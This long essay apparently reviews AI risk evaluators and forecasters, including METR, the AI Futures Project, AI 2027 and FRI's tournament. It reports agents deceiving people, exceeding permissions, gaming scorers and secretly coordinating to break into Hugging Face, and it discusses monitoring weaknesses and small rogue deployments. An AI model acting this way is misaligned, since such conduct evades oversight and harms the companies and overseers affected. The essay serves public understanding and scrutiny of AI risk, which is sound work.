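METR found mixed evidence on motive. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It looked at real incidents and the incentives that training created, and gave little weight to standard tests of a model's inclinations.

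As for opportunity, the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so people monitoring that reasoning would probably catch harmful behaviour. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of it, though their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and found weaknesses, but METR judged that these would be very hard for current models to exploit.

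METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

"Plausibly" is vague, and METR did not attach a probability to it. A small rogue deployment would also be far from a catastrophe. But the reassuring half of the conclusion rests largely on the agents not yet being good enough at hiding or resisting a shutdown. METR expected that to change as capabilities improved, so the report's reassurance was unlikely to last long.

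METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It does not seem to have published a second report by 23 November. Its list of updates up to that date includes none, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the list also omits the first report.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR got a much closer look at agents' behaviour after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI asked them back once to clear up questions about how it had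 put the data together, and again after they noted that the records were incomplete. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that happened to be impossible, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

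A capability score could have shown that the agents were able to break into a company, but researchers needed the transcripts to see why they did it. The explanation fits METR's finding in the spring that agents overreach to complete a task, not to gain lasting power. It is also more worrying in one respect, because some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Anyone who assumed that misbehaving agents would act alone would have underestimated what this group could do.

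The investigation was not a full risk assessment. It excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes, so the investigators could not tell the public whether the same thing was likely to happen again. They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR took its findings to lawmakers the next month. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told a subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Epoch could have said the same, but METR had specifically looked for evidence on whether people were losing control.

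### Who the embedded evaluators are

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies permanently, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic and Accenture were already running a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a test Accenture appears to fail.

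METR's arrangement is quite different. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space, and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has given up the right to block their publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and in mid-October METR was the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

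Press reports from October don't mention anyone in an equivalent role at OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, but that work, which METR announced on 22 October, was a single project with an end date.

Anthropic compared its scheme to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight that people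 had been asking for. They may both be right, since six people can investigate a few well-chosen questions in depth, but their silence on everything else wouldn't mean they had found it safe.

### What evaluators give up for access

METR usually responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Donations fund it, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains, though companies give it access to their models and credits for using them. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These credits pay for experiments and don't enrich anyone, so METR's answer is fair if the worry is about bribery.

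It does not help much with the worry about access. A company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions has no fee to withhold, but it can refuse to let the evaluator back in, and METR acknowledges that this affects its work. Any company could have left the Frontier Risk Report pilot silently, for any reason, before it approved any of its non-public information for publication, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, the passages a company removes before publication. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it made such choices partly because it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that it still stands by its conclusions.

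The terms have varied a good deal from one project to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Could leave silently or withhold its own non-public details; could not veto the report |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | Six days at OpenAI, with messages and transcripts | Could redact non-public information |
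| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Report on the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic (November) | About 11 weeks of work with internal data, and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded role at Anthropic (announced in October) | Close to an employee's | No veto; can ask for removals only in narrow categories |

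Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, although it appeared after Anthropic had announced the new ones. They expected different terms in future.

The November report on the pace of research is the hardest case for METR. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI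 systems.) METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a serious reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more without seeing what Anthropic removed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the redactions especially frustrated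 critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Secrecy does more damage in assessments of catastrophic AI risk than in an ordinary audit. Investors can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice, because accountants apply settled rules and investors know roughly what the opinion means. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants the evidence to be public so that others can help work out what the standards should be.

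The record still gives some reason to trust METR's judgement. The May review, in which METR publicly called Anthropic's argument inadequate, is probably the best evidence that it will criticise a company it depends on. The November estimate is less useful as a test of independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

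METR can also evaluate models without the developer's involvement, as it did with those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen, but only if outsiders can run them. As thezvi points out, the acceleration in Anthropic's case became clear only when analysts included models the company had not released. An evaluator who refused all conditions could have published everything it found, but it would have missed that acceleration, which was the most important finding.

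The objection therefore applies more to METR's reassurances than to its warnings. Companies have a strong incentive to remove embarrassing evidence and very little to remove comforting evidence, so a published warning has already passed their review. When METR reports that a risk is low, readers have to trust that nothing important is missing. METR's redaction statements help by disclosing whether its conclusions depended on material that a company removed, but METR decides what counts as important.

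A legal right of access would solve much of the problem, because evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to be allowed back. Leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that commits them to independent external auditors, but it is voluntary. Mother Jones reported in November that audit requirements were slowly taking shape in state laws and Congress, and that access for groups such as METR still depended on company policy.

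## The case for forecasters who also argue for a response

METR judges how dangerous AI systems are and mostly leaves the response to other people. The AI Futures Project forecasts a disaster and campaigns for ways to prevent it. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) does both in five minutes. He told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI research and development would be automated by the end of 2028, and that people would then depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what was happening. He wanted the government to demand far more transparency from AI companies and to redirect their computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for that research, and he proposed something like 10%.

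The simplest argument for doing both is that anyone who expects a catastrophe and has an idea of what would prevent it ought to say so. Forecasters may also have better ideas than most people, because they can use a model of what drives AI progress to estimate what would slow it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a change that lets the Project's model estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. Measurement could then show whether a policy was working. Kokotajlo told the senators that if companies really slowed down, the trend lines of progress towards automated research would bend downwards.

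Readers can also discount open advocacy more easily than hidden advocacy, which Pielke called stealth issue advocacy. Readers of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence, know what its authors want and can check their forecasts with that in mind. This is a better argument for openness than for campaigning, because forecasters can tell readers which way they lean without asking anyone to adopt a policy, as Sevilla did.

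### Grace's essay on slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who is best known for surveying AI researchers, published the essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022. She was puzzled that people who thought AI might kill everyone worked hard on making it safe but hardly discussed building it more slowly. Many of them assumed that nobody could hold back such a valuable technology. Grace replied that people had held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power.

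She also doubted that countries were trapped in an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. This may not hold if racing makes it more likely that everybody dies. If racing raised a country's chance of getting advanced AI first by 30 percentage points and the chance of human extinction by 2 points, it would be worthwhile only if coming second were more than a fifteenth (2/30) as bad as extinction. A government that thinks coming second is less bad than that should not race, even if it knows its rival will.

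Grace asked people to take an option seriously but did not present a detailed programme. Her essay was separate from her surveys, so a reader could reject one and still use the other. Forecast and argument are harder to separate when the forecast is itself a story about a disaster.

### From a scenario to a plan

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, criticises claims about the future for often being vague. The AI Futures Project chose to be as concrete as it could, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. It also wanted to avoid abstractions like "doom" and "utopia".

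Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on that essay could take it for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, as the AI Futures Project's *About Us* acknowledges.

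*AI 2027* disclaimed any recommendation, but its authors made one in July 2026 with *Plan A*, whose subtitle calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. A month after *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulation within the United States. Kokotajlo treats the plan's merits as a separate question from whether policymakers will adopt it, and Lawfare notes that he has already changed his estimate of how likely they are to do so.

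### How the forecast reached 2027

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic led the work on when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do all the coding involved in AI research much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. The company FutureSearch contributed independent forecasts. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a given success rate. Their other method estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the differences between those tests and real work.

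The time-horizon method needs a starting point, a doubling time and an endpoint. In early 2025 the best model had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four and a half months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, getting there takes a little over 16 doublings, or about six years.

The forecasters thought growth might well be faster than this. In one version of their model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so that the time needed for n doublings was

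time = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

where T is the length of the first doubling. With the same inputs, the wait falls from about six years to about three. The model then shortened it further by assuming that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, until progress was about five times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived.

A separate forecast covered the step from that coder to superintelligence. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without help from AI, then divided by an assumed speed-up. They thought people would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matched the best human researchers at everything. At five times the normal speed, that would take nearly ten months. They assumed the speed-up would rise steadily from five to 25 times along the way, which shortens it to about five months. For the later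 stages they assumed speed-ups in the hundreds and then the thousands.

| Step in the forecast | What the data supplied | What the forecasters had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its growth | METR's tests of successive models | Which years to extrapolate from |
| Shape of future growth | A few recent models above the older trend | Whether each doubling would keep getting shorter |
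| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Almost nothing | The length, and how to allow for messier real work |
| Speed-up from AI doing AI research | A little evidence on early coding tools | Its size at every later stage |
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence | No direct observations | How long people would take, and how much faster AI would be |

The data mostly describe where AI was in early 2025, and the case for 2027 as the decisive year rests almost entirely on judgement. The model's median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found yet.

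### titotal's critique and the reply

A physicist who blogs as titotal found some of those mistakes. In his June 2025 essay, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", he mainly criticised the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

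The accelerating curve makes the forecast's main measurement, its starting point, nearly irrelevant. Suppose the best AI of early 2025 could only manage tasks that take a person one second rather than 15 minutes, a 900-fold difference. That would delay a ten-year horizon by about 44 months on a plain exponential, but by only five months on the accelerating curve.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched METR's earlier results poorly. And he showed that a graph the Project had shared did not display the curve its model produced. He had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but he didn't want people to treat them as rigorous research and make important decisions on the strength of them.

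Lifland replied the same month. He acknowledged several of the errors, and the team revised the model and its description. But he defended accelerating growth. He argued that a person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, and that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up eventually, but it gives no reason to think that the acceleration began in 2025 or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland also thought that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, and that ignoring a rough forecast means relying on an even rougher one.

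The Project replaced the model in December 2025. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had largely conceded titotal's central point. They wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon full coding automation requires and different views about accelerating growth lead to vastly different predictions.

titotal's criticisms show that the model was poor evidence for 2027, but they don't show that AI will develop slowly. Early results have actually been kind to the curve. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found METR's 80% horizon growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model. (Against the faulty graph the figure was only 0.66.) This is much weaker support than it looks, because the two curves barely separate at first. After a year the accelerating curve puts the horizon only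 about 20% above the plain exponential, which is too small a gap for these measurements to detect reliably.

### Grades and revisions

The same grading, in February 2026, covered the scenario's predictions for 2025 as a whole. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, where they had predicted three to nine.

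They scored their own predictions, which left them some important choices. They averaged by category so that seven predictions about compute would not dominate the result. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a higher figure, 75%, so they at least chose the harsher method. When they repeated the exercise later in 2026, they found a pace of 70–90%, but they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this range is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%. They also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, China brings its AI projects together under state direction in mid-2026, and as far as they could tell this had not happened.

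Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts in both directions. They now forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030 on 2 April 2026. Part of the change came from new METR data. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision.

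In August they added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time to automated coder = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for d, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which researchers struggle to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, citing a METR study whose figures METR thought were too low. Using 1.04 for U₀ moves the date to spring 2030.

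Kokotajlo found it striking that this method, the time horizon method and a third based on company revenue "independently" gave him nearly the same answer. The methods use different data, but he guessed the key parameters for all three. The authors acknowledge that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

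In the August update, all the authors also began to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had not made clear whether they allowed for a government slowdown, and some of the authors had assumed there would be none. This ambiguity was awkward for a group that wants governments to slow AI down, because its forecasts would look wrong if a campaign for delay succeeded.

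Overall, the August dates were only slightly earlier than those in April. In November, after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as expecting the intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. Ramez Naam argued the same month, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that reality was falling further behind the original scenario. He noted that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

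### Whether the story outran the evidence

Adding detail to a prediction can make it seem more likely when it should seem less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the first event includes the second and so must be at least as likely. By the same logic, a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening as told.

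*AI 2027* is open to this objection, particularly in its later chapters. The authors start their wargames in April 2027 of the scenario because they consider it the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Superintelligence and both endings come after that, and Alexander describes them as vividly as the earlier events. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He is right that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but that is true of every detailed scenario, and the main warning can be right even if some details are wrong. The detail also made the February grading possible, since a vaguer warning would have left much less to grade.

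The year in AI 2027's title probably misled more people than the prose did. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. The most likely single year can still have only, say, a 15% chance. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note explaining this to the scenario's website.

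By then Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario, according to Axios. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing the Guardian, reports that he apparently referred to it in May 2025 while discussing an AI arms race with China. In that interview, Vance worried that China might carry on if the United States paused. In the scenario, fear of China drives the American company towards disaster, so he seems to have read a warning about racing and still worried about losing the race. This is quite a good argument for recommending a response, because readers who aren't given a recommendation may choose the response that the forecaster most fears. But if Vance had read *Plan A*, he might have dismissed it.

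There is much less evidence that anyone in power acted on the scenario. Marcus claims that the United States built its national AI policy around the idea of imminent AGI, and that many of the scenario's talking points turned up in Washington, but he doesn't connect the scenario to a particular decision. The scenario's influence on other organisations is easier to see. The Project has run its wargame with congressional staffers and researchers from the leading AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, when it wrote its own. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, describes the scenario as a tool for strategic planning. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the Project's later model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

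The first big revision reached part of this audience, though not always accurately. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan noticed in late 2025 that the authors had moved their dates back, and was angry at having been misled. News reports followed in January. The Hungarian outlet Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to improve itself in the early 2030s at the earliest. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. The early 2030s were Lifland's median rather than an earliest date.

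The Project shares some of the blame, because the website for its new model showed forecasts based on Lifland's assumptions by default. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage and switched the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. By October their correction had 65 likes on the Project's blog, while the post announcing the model had 188. Likes are a crude measure of readership, but they suggest that the correction drew less attention even among people who follow the Project. A policymaker who relied on the January headlines would have kept a forecast of the early 2030s, although Kokotajlo had moved his to mid-2028 by April.

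## The case against using probabilities of catastrophe in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. These estimates are harder to check than forecasts of when AI will reach a particular capability. People will be able to see whether Kokotajlo's dates for the automated coder were early, late or about right. But if humans are still alive in 2100, a forecaster who gave a 3% chance of extinction by then and another who gave 0.003% can both claim that the outcome supports their forecast.

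The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't object to people forecasting existential risk out of academic interest or to guide private decisions. But governments can force people to do things, and the two argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, would harm the people who benefit from them. It would owe those people an explanation, and a forecaster's probability isn't an adequate one unless the forecaster can show how they arrived at it.

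The estimated probability of catastrophe strongly affects a cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths, which could justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. A 0.01% chance means 800,000. If officials also count everyone who might otherwise be born, even a tiny probability can outweigh every other consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

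### Where the number could come from

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class might give a different estimate.

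People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons lets anyone predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that history offers qualitative lessons, but they deny that such distant comparisons can produce a number good enough for policy.

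A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of historical examples. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it would match the human brain, but they also have to guess how much computation the brain does. Epoch's data can improve other parts of such a model, such as how soon developers could afford a given amount of computing power, but researchers can't use it to tell whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

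Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements differ greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022. A quarter of the AI experts in it put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave figures too close to zero to see on FRI's graph. Those two points are at least a hundredfold apart, but they compare the high end of one group with the low end of the other. The gap between typical members of the two groups was about eightfold, which is still too wide to be of much use to an insurer.

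### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a probability of catastrophe that a forecaster can't explain, because it shows almost nothing about how well someone judges very small probabilities. They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true figure. G does the same, except that it reports 1% for anything less likely than that, so it overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. How many forecasts would they need to make for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score?

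A forecaster's score depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

If G's floor is e, the two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below e, which make up a fraction e of the total. G's expected logarithmic score on those events is worse by an amount of the order of e, so the average gap over all events is of the order of e². The Brier score squares errors, so its gap is of the order of e² on those events and e³ on average.

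Luck has to be small enough for this gap to show. Each forecast's score varies with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts varies by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes visible only when

√(0.1/N) is much less than e², which takes about 1/e⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score

√(0.1/N) is much less than e³, which takes about 1/e⁶ forecasts under the Brier score

With a floor of 1%, that means about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Metaculus users made about 1.9 million predictions in total in the site's first ten years.

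Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable". In their example F and G forecast different events, so most of the noise comes from one of them having luckier events than the other. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. The number of forecasts needed to detect the exaggeration would then fall to roughly 10/e², or about 100,000, under either rule. It would fall to about a thousand if the questions covered only events with a true probability below 1%, because about five of those events would happen, whereas G would have predicted ten.

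Even a thousand is too many for existential risk, though, because forecasters would need a thousand rare dangers similar enough to AI for skill at judging them to carry over, and no such set exists. So this argument depends on the missing reference class more than the huge numbers suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasters may lean towards high numbers. They suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score could add to this, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, their best forecast under this rule is the average, just over 0.5%, which is about 5,000 times the lower figure. But 0.5% is the right overall estimate for someone with those beliefs, so the rule isn't really inflating the forecast.

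### The 2022 tournament

FRI's researchers knew about many of these problems before their tournament began in June 2022. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk". Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the long-run outcome. They designed the tournament partly to get around these problems. According to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), it gave people incentives to explain and update their views and to persuade others, as well as to forecast.

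It ran until the end of October with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. (An FRI post on the EA Forum gives these numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives them the other way round, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the 80 must be the experts.)

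The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams that discussed the questions and agreed on a joint forecast. Each team wrote a summary with the best argument for its median and the reasons someone might give a higher or lower forecast. FRI offered prizes for good explanations.

FRI needed another kind of incentive for questions about dates after 2030, since nobody will know the answers for decades. It used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own probability and then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted best scored higher. The idea is that people who think hard about a question tend to approach the truth, so an accurate prediction of their answers should also be close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is little evidence to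 think about. They also warn that participants in any future tournament may copy the published medians as an obvious answer.

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The median estimates for AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
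| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither outcome is quite the same as existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent but need not kill anyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

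### Why nobody changed their mind

After four months and millions of words of argument, the groups ended the tournament about as far apart as they began. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were patiently weighing the evidence. They thought it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

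Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence to change anyone's mind. They read the reasons forecasters gave and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Some forecasters suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a superforecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

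Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, gave a less flattering explanation for the disagreement, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions by asking each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. If he is right, a better-run debate might have narrowed the disagreement. But FRI later ran a smaller project in which worried and sceptical forecasters spent much longer on AI alone, and they barely converged either.

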